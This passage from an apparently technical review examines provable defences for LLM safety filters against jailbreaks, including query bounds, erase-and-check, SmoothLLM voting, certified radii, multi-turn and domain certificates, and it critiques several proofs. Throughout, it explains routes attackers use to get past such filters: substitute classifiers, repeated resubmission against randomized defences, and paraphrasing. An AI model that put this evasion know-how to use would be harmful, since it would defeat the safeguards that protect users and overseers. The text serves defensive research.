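Głuch and Urbanke also study a small neural network that squares its inputs and has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network learns an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) as its boundary. The training data look the same from every direction, so the attacker can't know in advance which way the ellipsoid points. Głuch and Urbanke argue that finding out takes a number of queries at least proportional to d. They proved this only for a simplified model, in which the errors form a single cap covering 1% of the sphere and facing a random direction, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect roughly d² queries to be enough.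 For d = 500, an attack would then need between 500 and 250,000 queries, up to constant factors.

Another of their theorems connects the bound to accuracy. Suppose training produces a classifier that misclassifies any given input, altered or not, with probability at most δ, and that an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier could still cause errors on a share η of inputs. An attacker who relies on queries then needs at least log2(η/(3δ)) of them to reach half of that share with high probability. With δ at 10^-20 and η at one half, the bound is about 64 queries, and halving δ adds only one more.

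Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add randomness to any existing classifier while at most doubling its error rate. The guarantee holds for on the order of s/(√d · r) queries, where s is the distance between the classes, d is the number of input dimensions, and r is the largest alteration the attacker may make. If inputs have 10,000 dimensions and alterations are limited to a thousandth of the distance between classes, the guarantee covers on the order of ten queries. They present the method as an example of what a generic defence could look like and say that much more work is needed.

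### How secret a trained classifier is

All of these bounds assume that the defender has a secret that affects which prompts get past the classifier. For a trained classifier, that secret is the training sample and the random choices made during training. If retraining with a new sample and new random choices would produce a classifier that misses the same prompts, an attacker could train a copy, find a prompt that gets past it, and send that prompt to the real system as the first query. Then p0 is close to 1, and the counting bound gives no useful guarantee even for a single attempt.

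Separately trained classifiers probably share some blind spots. Głuch and Urbanke base their definition partly on experiments with substitute networks. In these experiments, an attacker trains a new network on the target's answers and uses it to find inputs that also fool the target. Those attackers did use queries, but errors that carry over between networks suggest that a copy trained without the target's answers might share some too. Training data is another source of shared errors in safety classifiers. Sharma and colleagues generated their training data from a written list of rules, so a kind of disguise that the list and the rewriting methods overlooked would be missing from every new sample.

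A developer can test for this by training, say, 100 classifiers with different samples and seeds. If one prompt gets past 60 of them, p0 is probably around 60% or higher. The test is much less useful for showing that p0 is small. If a prompt gets past none of the 100, its true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Other prompts that nobody tried could have higher rates, and p0 is the maximum over all prompts. Showing by sampling alone that even one prompt has a rate as low as 2^-40 would take trillions of retrained classifiers.

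Ordinary miss rates also set a minimum for p0. The best single prompt succeeds at least as often as the average prompt in any fixed collection, so if retrained classifiers miss 1% of a collection on average, p0 is at least 1%. With p0 at 1%, the counting bound gives no guarantee after seven queries, and closing the account at the third flag extends this only to nine. For an attacker who sends only harmful requests, the bound is q · p0, which gives no guarantee after 100 queries.

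A p0 of 2^-40 is therefore more realistic when the secret comes from a designed random key than when it comes from chance variation in training. The keyed Bloom filters described earlier have such a key. For classifiers that judge prompts by their meaning, researchers have yet to invent a secret that changes which harmful prompts get through while leaving almost no prompt that gets past every version.

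### The same problem in data analysis

Statisticians face a similar problem when an analyst tests one idea on a dataset and uses the result to choose the next. The analyst may end up with a finding that holds only in that dataset. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) give the example of data science competitions hosted by the company Kaggle. Participants submit models, see their scores on a hidden test set, and submit improved versions. When the organisers score the final entries on fresh data, the results are often noticeably worse, because the participants had used the scores to adapt their models to the hidden set.

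In adaptive data analysis, the data set corresponds to the classifier's secret, and a false finding corresponds to a successful attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the same counting bound for this setting. If any analysis chosen in advance goes wrong with probability at most β, and the earlier results fit into k bits, then an analysis chosen after seeing those results goes wrong with probability at most 2^k · β. The paper also proposes SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about held-out data. It relies on most answers being unsurprising, because a transcript with few surprises has a short description, for the same reason that a transcript with few flags does.

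The bound is more useful to statisticians because their β is tiny. Suppose the hidden set has 10,000 independent examples, and a failure means that a model's accuracy on them exceeds its true accuracy by at least five percentage points. For a model chosen in advance, a standard inequality shows that β is at most e^-50, or about 2^-72. After fifty yes-or-no answers, the bound is still below one in four million. β is this small because the errors of 10,000 independent examples mostly cancel out. Averaging does not reduce a safety classifier's p0 in this way, because p0 is the chance that a single well-chosen prompt gets through.

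Dwork and colleagues also use differential privacy to limit what answers reveal without limiting their number. Differential privacy requires that replacing any one example in the data barely changes the probability of any output, and an algorithm usually meets this requirement by adding random noise. In their 2015 paper, a sufficiently strict version of the requirement keeps the probability of a failure below 3√β, however long the answers are. With 100,000 examples and β at 2^-40, that bound is about three in a million, provided that replacing one example changes the probability of any whole transcript by no more than about 1.2%.

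A safety classifier that used this method would make noisy decisions on borderline prompts. The noise could flag a harmless prompt, which annoys an honest user, or pass a harmful one, which lets the attacker succeed. The method also can't protect a classifier that has a high failure probability p0 on attempts chosen in advance.

Even in data analysis, adding noise works only for a limited number of questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) studies a system that holds n examples and has to estimate averages for the wider population. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the system can answer exponentially many of them accurately. If each question may depend on earlier answers, no efficient system can reliably stay accurate for more than about n³ questions, assuming that one-way functions exist. Dwork and colleagues note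 that later work lowered this limit to about n², which nearly matches what a simple method from their 2014 paper achieves by adding independent noise to each answer. With 1,000 examples, the limit is on the order of a million questions, ignoring smaller factors.

In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the analyst recovers the hidden examples one at a time, using roughly n² questions for each. After recovering almost all of them, the analyst can easily find a question that the system gets badly wrong. The attack uses one-way functions, which help the defender in the case of Bloom filters, to encrypt parts of each question so that the system can't tell what the question implies about data outside its own sample. The theorem shows that having to answer accurately can be enough to make a system reveal its secret, but it doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers, which label one text at a time and don't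 estimate averages.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Counting transcripts treats every answer as if it revealed a full bit, although most answers reveal much less. If the classifier flags nearly everything an attacker sends, another flag is hardly news. Mutual information measures this. It is the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity, such as an answer Z, reduces uncertainty about another, such as a hidden property T. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin claim that if each answer carries at most I bits about T, any attacker who wants to be wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

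N ≥ log2(1/ε)/I

queries, even if each query depends on the earlier answers.

Kaneko and Baldwin compared this formula with attacks on seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract a developer's hidden instructions, to get harmful answers, or to recover text that a model had been made to forget. On GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, they tested only the attacks meant to get harmful answers. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's written reasoning, the answer with its logits (the scores the model gives to possible tokens), or all three. For each combination, they trained a small network to estimate I and counted the queries until an attack succeeded, up to 2,000.

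If N is proportional to 1/I, a plot of log N against log I is a straight line with slope −1. For the adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1. One DeepSeek-R1 result has a p-value of 0.039, which is below the usual cut-off, but that is unsurprising among so many tests. For attacks that only paraphrased a starting prompt, the average slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw logits needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen.

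These results support hiding logits and reasoning from users, but the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose T is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question, and one query reveals it without error. Then I = 1 bit, and the attacker needs one query. With ε = 0.01, the formula requires log2(100)/1, or about 6.6 queries.

The proof misapplies Fano's inequality, a standard result about how much information a reliable guess requires. For a fair yes-or-no question, the inequality gives N · I ≥ 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains if the guess is wrong with probability ε. The proof goes from H(ε) < log2(1/ε) to N · I ≥ log2(1/ε), but this doesn't follow, because replacing H(ε) with a larger number only weakens the inequality. At ε = 0.01, H(ε) is about 0.08, so the correct bound is N ≥ 0.92/I, which agrees with the one query actually needed.

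Fano's inequality does support a similar bound when there are many possible secrets. If T is equally likely to be any of K values, the attacker needs at least ((1 − ε) · log2(K) − 1)/I queries. With 2^40 possible secrets, one-bit answers and ε = 0.01, that is 39 queries. The simpler formula, log2(1/ε)/I, is also valid if K is large enough (more than about 210 at ε = 0.01), but it is a weak bound, giving only seven queries in this example.

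The formula also gives the right order of magnitude for very noisy answers. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question is correct only 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each answer then carries about 0.029 bits, and the formula gives 229 queries for an error of 1%. A majority vote achieves the same error with about 130, so the formula is not a true lower limit here either, but the number of queries does grow with log(1/ε) and falls as I increases.

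Even the correct version of the bound is weak when the attacker needs to succeed only rarely. If there are 2^40 equally likely secrets and the attacker wants only a 1% chance of guessing the right one, ε is 0.99 and the expression from Fano's inequality is negative. The counting bound still requires at least 34 one-bit answers. Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when there is a small chance of a complete leak. If a system reveals a whole 40-bit secret one time in 40 and nothing otherwise, it leaks one bit on average, yet the attacker succeeds 2.5% of the time. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about data analysis and use a stricter measure, called max-information, which limits how much any answer can change the odds.

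The experiments also don't match the theorem. The theorem concerns inferring a hidden property T that stays fixed throughout the attack, while the experiments count queries until some prompt works. For harmful answers, T is a success label that another classifier computes from the model's reply. The attacker sees that reply in all four settings, so in principle logits can't add information about the label. The measured increases may partly reflect how much the small network managed to extract from each signal. The estimates also describe only the queries that these particular attacks sent, whereas a lower bound for every attacker has to account for the most revealing query anyone could send.

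Finding a prompt that works can be much easier than working out the secret. Suppose a filter has 1,000 possible disguises and a random 100 of them get through. Identifying all 100 takes at least 465 yes-or-no answers, because there are about 2^464 ways to choose them. An attacker who tries one disguise after another finds a working one after about ten attempts on average. So a proof that nobody can reconstruct the classifier within the query budget would not show that it is safe. The counting bound avoids this problem because p0 is the chance that an attempt works, whatever the attacker knows about the secret. Here p0 is 10%, so the bound guarantees nothing after four queries.

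## Certificates for prompts changed by a limited amount

If a blind attempt has even a modest chance of success, the counting bound guarantees nothing after a few queries. A certificate instead assumes a limit on how much the attacker changes a prompt, so it holds for any number of queries. A certificate for 20 added tokens can't be established by testing every possibility, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of that length.

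### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that wraps around any existing safety filter. Suppose an attacker adds tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defender chooses the maximum number of tokens to erase, d, and runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts, the defender blocks the prompt.

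If the attacker added seven tokens and d is 20, one of the 21 texts is the original harmful prompt. If the filter flags that prompt, erase-and-check must block the longer one, regardless of which seven tokens the attacker chose or how many queries it took to find them. The proof depends only on whether the filter flags the original prompt, so the defender can measure the certified detection rate by running the filter on unmodified harmful prompts.

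Kumar and colleagues measured detection rates on prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, caught 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 prompts it was tested on. An attack that added 12 tokens cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero when the filter was used on its own, but inside erase-and-check the same filter provably keeps the rate it had on the plain prompts.

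The guarantee covers only prompts that the filter catches when they are undisguised, so an attacker can choose one of the 8% that Llama 2 misses. The 100% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and there were only 120 of them. A filter that misses 2.5% of undisguised harmful prompts would still catch all 120 about one time in twenty.

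The attacker may also put the extra tokens in the middle of the prompt, as one block or scattered. The defender then has to try every block, or every combination of tokens, that the attacker could have added. For a received text of 100 tokens, the number of checks is:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
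| Scattered | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered | 6 | about 1.3 billion |

With DistilBERT on one high-end graphics processor, checking a prompt for an added ending of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six, on prompts that must have been much shorter than 100 tokens. The check for added endings would be fast enough for a chat service, but the check for six scattered tokens would be too slow.

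Each extra check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its errors were independent, the false positive rate would be 2.1% with 21 checks and 84% with 1,811. In practice the texts overlap heavily, so the errors mostly coincide. Llama 2 still passed 97% of harmless prompts when the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, but it did worse when the procedure erased blocks from the middle. DistilBERT, whose training included fragments of harmless prompts, passed 118 of 120 even with erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. But two errors in 120 are consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%, a difference that would matter a lot to a company.

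Better training can't remove all of these false positives. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is harmless, but erasing its ending leaves "How do I build a bomb". If the filter flags the shorter question, erase-and-check must also block the longer one, because it can't determine whether an attacker added the last word.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the erased texts, a version that has no certificate. It caught over 90% of prompts from one automated attack in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample contains the original prompt only 30% of the time, so most of these detections must have come from other erased texts that happened to expose the request.

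Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only text added to the request. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, erasing text cannot restore the original word, so the proof no longer applies.

### A vote among random copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in a string produced by an automated attack cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence therefore makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge, usually another program, decides which answers are harmful. The user receives an answer from the majority side, or a harmless one if there is a tie.

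Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. Because the random changes to each copy are independent, the probability of stopping the attack is

P(stopped) = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Then α is the probability that the random changes replace at least k of the string's characters with different ones. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, including 95 in the attack string. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes break the attack, α is about 0.99, and if it takes eight, α is about 0.78. With α at 0.8 and ten copies, the vote stops the attack with probability 0.9936.

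This formula covers only prompts that are k-unstable, whereas erase-and-check covers every prompt within some distance of a known one. An attacker who knows the defence therefore has good reason to look for a prompt that isn't k-unstable. Robey and colleagues tested one attack adapted to their defence and found it no stronger than the ordinary version, but that result doesn't guarantee the same for other adapted attacks.

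In the same paper's other tests, the defence worked better against attacks that fail when a few characters change. With more than six copies of the prompt, the success rate of the best-known automated attack fell from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Against PAIR, which attacks in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it did far better on GPT-3.5. The model also has to answer every prompt N times, and garbled prompts make it less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

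Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it fails. Success rates decline gradually as more characters change, without dropping to zero at any particular k. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, "(k, ε)-unstable", under which the attack still works with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. This gives

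α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes land in the attack string)

In the paper's worked example, the attack string makes up 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, the defence alters 24, and an organisation accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. At least six changes land in the string with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies to reach a 95% chance of stopping the attack. By its formula, two copies would be enough to reach that target, and ten would stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

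The weak point is ε, which must hold for the particular string that the attacker sends, whereas the curve is an average over many strings. The average can be low even if a few strings survive nearly every set of changes, just as the failure rate on test prompts can be low even if one prompt always works. The vote would fail against such a string however many copies the defender made, and a patient attacker would keep looking until they found one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies, and they acknowledge that their fitted curves may not hold for other models and attacks.

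### Submitting the same prompt again

The figure of 0.9936 applies to a single submission. If the defence draws new random changes each time, an attacker can send the same prompt again and wait for an unlucky draw. By the composition rule given earlier, the chance that at least one submission gets through is 1 − 0.9936^q:

| Submissions (q) | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64% |
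| 10 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. In tests on image classifiers that take a vote among noisy copies of the image, accuracy fell steadily as the attacker resubmitted the same image.

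The defender can respond by increasing the number of copies. With α still at 0.8, going from ten copies to 38 keeps an attacker with 1,000 submissions below a 1% chance of success, but takes about four times as much computation. This works only if α is above one half for every prompt the attacker can find. Against a prompt with α = 0.4, ten copies stop 37% of submissions and 38 copies stop only 14%, because adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the more likely outcome for a single copy.

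Lucas and colleagues propose removing the randomness by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so the same image always receives the same noise and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. This barely reduced the voting defence's robustness against direct attacks when the vote used at least about five noisy copies. Another defence, DiffPure, withstood 88% of attacks with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating among three patterns brought it back to 88%.

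A text service could do something similar by deriving the random changes from a secret key and the prompt. Identical prompts would then always get the same verdict. But adding a space or a full stop creates a new prompt, which gets new random changes. If an attacker has 100 equally effective variants of this kind, the chance of getting at least one through is again about 47%. The service could ignore spacing and punctuation when it derives the changes, but there are too many trivial rewordings to ignore them all. Altering the same positions in every prompt would make the defence a fixed classifier, and each answer would reveal something about which positions it alters.

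Erase-and-check doesn't have this problem if its filter always classifies the same text the same way, as DistilBERT does. Llama 2's classifications vary from run to run, so some prompts it usually catches may get through on a later attempt.

### How far a vote can fall

The vote in SmoothLLM has no guarantee without an assumption about the attack. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) derive a guarantee that covers every attack within a given distance. Suppose a detector sees random copies of a harmful prompt, each with some tokens left out, and flags 95% of them. The attacker then changes two tokens. If 80% of the copies leave out both of those tokens, the detector's output on those copies stays the same. In the worst case, the detector flagged all of the other 20% before the change and flags none of them afterward. It therefore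 still flags at least 75% of the copies, whatever the attacker changes those two tokens to.

For other kinds of random change, a copy may be more likely to come from the original prompt than from the attacked one, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues calculate the worst case by imagining a detector whose 95% consists of the copies that are least likely under the attacked prompt relative to the original. This is a version of the knapsack problem (filling a bag of fixed capacity with the most valuable items), which standard algorithms solve exactly. The resulting bound is the best possible when only the detector's 95% is known.

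The certified radii are small. On AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covers an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, or 6.41 tokens added at the end. With Llama 3, the averages are 1.54 and 6.41. The proof uses the share of all possible random copies that the detector flags, but a real service estimates that share from a sample, so an attacker may still get through by resubmitting the same prompt. The proof also covers only the detector's verdict, and the same method gives no practical bound on whether the guarded model's own answer is safe.

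Chen and colleagues also used full access to the models to attack existing defences. Four defences without randomness withstood 0% to 2% of attacks, and three randomised ones withstood 62% to 88%. They conclude that the randomness hindered the attack and that a better attack would succeed, so they don't treat the higher figures as evidence of robustness. Their reason is that a good detector ought to change its verdict for some endings of 20 tokens, since an added ending such as "do not answer this question" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The example also suggests that certificates are useful only up to a limited radius, because a large enough radius around any harmful prompt includes harmless ones.

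### Claims of larger radii

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii for Certified Semantic Smoothing. This method makes many copies of each prompt, hides a random part of each copy while keeping the application's fixed template intact, and takes a majority vote over the copies. They fine-tuned Llama 3 to judge prompts from the visible part alone. They report that, with 70% of the tokens visible, the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens and one attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

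The fall in the success rate is a measurement and doesn't depend on the theory, but the radius does, and the proof doesn't support it. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, then 70% of copies include any given token. Changing that one token can therefore alter 70% of the votes, which is enough to reverse any majority. In general, let ρ be the share of copies that show none of the changed tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, of which each copy shows s and the attacker changes d,

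ρ = C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

The winning side's lead, as a fraction of all votes, must exceed 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this threshold in their proof but give it as 1 − 2ρ in their theorem. With 70% of tokens visible and one token changed, ρ is 0.3. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible, while the condition in the theorem requires only a lead of more than 0.4.

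Even the printed condition doesn't give the reported radius. With the paper's 100,000 random copies and 99.9% confidence, it would certify at most seven changed tokens if every copy agreed. With 10% of the tokens visible, the correct condition allows up to six, compared with a reported median of 28. At that setting, the model scores 34.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is about half its score with 70% visible.

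A defender can get a larger radius by requiring less than a majority of flagged copies to block a prompt. Suppose the detector flags every copy of the original prompt, and the service blocks a prompt whenever the detector flags more than 5% of its copies. With 70% of tokens visible, about 9% of copies still show neither of two changed tokens, so the certificate covers two changes, while a majority vote would cover none. However, the service also blocks any harmless prompt if the detector flags more than 5% of its copies. Erase-and-check uses the lowest possible threshold, blocking a prompt if the detector flags even one of the texts it checks, so it can certify 20 added tokens where a majority vote certifies six or seven.

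In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to enlarge the radius by making the random copies more like the original. A language model first cuts the prompt down to its most important words. The method then replaces some of these with synonyms from a dictionary, groups the copies by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. Looking up synonyms takes much less computation than having a language model fill the gaps. They report larger radii than earlier certified methods, with less computation.

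Wang and colleagues prove that the verdict holds if the lead exceeds 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the replacements preserve meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but the guarantee covers every attack only if γ is valid for every changed prompt, and measuring γ on examples can't show that. Their theorem that grouping increases the radius assumes that grouping raises the leading verdict's share of the vote and lowers every other's, which is most of what one would want to prove. The radius is also a whole number of words, so a small gain in votes may not change it.

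The certificate applies to the shortened prompt, not to the one the user typed. An attacker who changes a single word might cause the language model to keep a different set of important words, and the shortened prompt could then differ in many places. A radius of three words for the shortened prompt therefore doesn't guarantee protection against even one changed word in the original.

### Conversations of several turns

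An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend certificates to this case in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They assume the attacker sees each answer before writing the next message, but must keep every message within five character edits of a reference message. Suppose that from any safe state, whatever the attacker does within that limit, the conversation stays safe for one more turn with probability at least p. Then it stays safe for T turns with probability at least p^T. With p = 0.95, the bound is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

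They propose to improve on this with a property called safety persistence. It requires that, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region with probability at least β. The bound is then β^T, which they say is better whenever β is larger than p. But β covers staying safe as well as keeping that distance, so if β and p both describe the worst case, β can't be larger than p and the new bound is never better.

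Their other bound divides conversations into clusters and treats moves between clusters separately. In an example with 20 turns, it raises the guarantee from 12% to 24%. The example assumes that a conversation stays safe and in its cluster with probability at least 0.98, but also that the worst-case probability of staying safe at all is 0.9. These assumptions appear to conflict in the same way.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 stay safe, the true probability of staying safe could be as low as 97% at 95% confidence, which guarantees only about a 55% chance of staying safe over 20 turns. Sampling also doesn't reveal what the worst permitted message would do. On six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conversations stayed safe more often than the bounds required, even under an attack that gradually changes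 the subject. That attack goes far beyond five character edits, so the result is a measurement that no certificate covers.

### Checking the classifier's internal values

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues analyze a classifier's internal values, called activations, instead of measuring changes to text. The classifier's last step turns a list of activations x into a score σ(w·x + b), where the weights w and the constant b are fixed. They run known harmful prompts through the classifier, record the activations, and draw a box around them. They then check whether every point in the box scores above the threshold τ.

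The check is quick because a higher w·x + b always means a higher score, so the lowest score is at one corner of the box. If each activation x_i lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest value before applying σ is

z_min = Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b

and the whole box passes if σ(z_min) > τ. For a small example, take w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Two harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), with scores of 0.73 and 0.95, so the classifier flags both. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in one direction and from 0 to 2 in the other. Its worst corner is (1, 2), where z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box fails.

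Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic examples. They rotated the boxes to fit the data closely and also tried separate boxes for clusters of similar prompts. For every classifier, at both thresholds, the check found points inside the boxes that scored too low.

A failing corner may not correspond to any text. In the small example, no prompt produced the activations (1, 2), and perhaps none can. Prompts are discrete, so they produce only certain points, while a box includes all the points in between, even combinations of values that never occur together. A point can't be traced back to a prompt either, because the last step compresses an entire text into one list of numbers.

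Some of the failures here are real, though, because several of the 10,000 harmful examples scored far below the thresholds. The lowest score for the Llama classifier was 0.003, and its threshold is 0.80. A box drawn around all the examples fails if any one of them does, so running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have shown the same weakness.

Even if the boxes passed, they would guarantee little, because most new harmful prompts would fall outside them. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts not used to build it, and using separate boxes raised this to at most 28%. The method also checks only the last step, so it doesn't limit how far a small change to the text can move the activations.

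Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations and calculated what share of each would score above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real prompts may not follow it, and an attacker would deliberately look for unusual ones. Lower thresholds raised the share to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test examples and GPT-2 flagged 83.

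### Paraphrases

None of these certificates for changed text covers an attacker who rewrites a request from scratch, which a language model can do in seconds. For example, "How do I pick a lock?" and "What technique opens a pin tumbler without its key?" ask for nearly the same thing but share almost no words. A radius of two changed tokens around the first question doesn't cover the second, and neither would a radius of six. Erasing words from the second question never produces the first.

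Increasing the radius doesn't solve this. The lock question has about seven tokens, so a radius large enough to include its paraphrases would also include every other question of about that length, most of them harmless.

A defender needs a measure of distance based on meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) takes a step towards this with a defence that votes among copies of a prompt that have different wording but the same meaning. In tests on three models and three attacks, this gave a better balance of robustness and ordinary performance than earlier defences. These results are empirical, and a certificate of the kind that Chen and colleagues derive would also need a lower bound on how often a request and its paraphrase lead to the same rewritten copies. That bound is the ratio of binomial coefficients ρ when the defence hides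 random tokens. If a language model does the rewriting, the bound depends on how the model rewrites every possible paraphrase, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

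## Guarantees about what the model can output

A limit on the model's answers can hold for every prompt, including paraphrases, unlike a limit on changes to the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose such a limit for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. For a given text y, they seek an upper bound ε_y on the probability that the system outputs exactly y, whatever the prompt. A system has a domain certificate at level ε if, for every prompt, this probability is at most ε for each text in a forbidden set.

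### A guide that never sees the prompt

Their algorithm, VALID, uses two language models. The large model L writes the answers. The guide G is a much smaller model that has read only texts on the permitted topic, so it gives other texts a very low probability. The service handles a prompt x as follows:

1. L writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The service calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text without seeing any prompt.
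3. If log2(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most k·N, the user receives the answer. The defender chooses the threshold k.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the service declines to answer.

An answer that passes the test satisfies L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). An answer that fails it never reaches the user. Each of the T attempts therefore delivers the text y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), which gives

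P(output is y) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker can't affect the bound.

For k = 3, T = 1 and an answer of 20 tokens, if the guide assigns an off-topic text an average probability of 1/100 per token, the bound is (8 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^-22. If the guide assigns an on-topic text an average of 1/4 per token, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't restrict that text.

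A prompt that tells the large model to repeat a forbidden sentence makes that sentence almost certain, so the ratio is very large and the service rejects the sentence. The sentence gets through only if it is unlikely given the prompt. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker can at best raise the sentence's probability to just below the limit.

### The cost in refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model that they trained on about 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs. With k set so that the service refused 10% of good answers, at least 95% of off-topic test texts had a bound below 10^-10 on all three topics. Keeping the bound below 10^-5 for every off-topic test text is harder, because a single text with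 a high bound is enough to miss the target. The medical system had to refuse 15% of good answers to achieve this. Letting the model try five times instead of once roughly halved the refusals at most thresholds, while the bound grew only fivefold.

The certificate lowered scores on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at ε = 10^-5 and 47.7% at 10^-10. A question counted only if the model chose the right option and the service would also have let the correct written answer through. On medical and biological questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the system scored only 37.1% even at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10^-10. The guide had been trained on research questions, so it classed exam questions as partly off-topic.

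Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, started from an existing language model with a billion parameters and trained it on 20,000 medical and 20,000 other texts. They also reran VALID with its published guide, and their figures are far below the original ones:

| Guide | PubMedQA score at ε = 10^-5 | PubMedQA score at ε = 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
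| VALID, as first reported | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as rerun in 2026 | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| New guide, trained as a language model | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| New guide, trained as a classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The first two rows probably differ because the 2026 paper used a wider range of off-topic texts, including chatbot conversations. The worst text in the collection sets the certificate, so a more varied collection usually gives a weaker certificate. On one set of real conversations, VALID had to refuse more than half of good answers to reach any meaningful bound.

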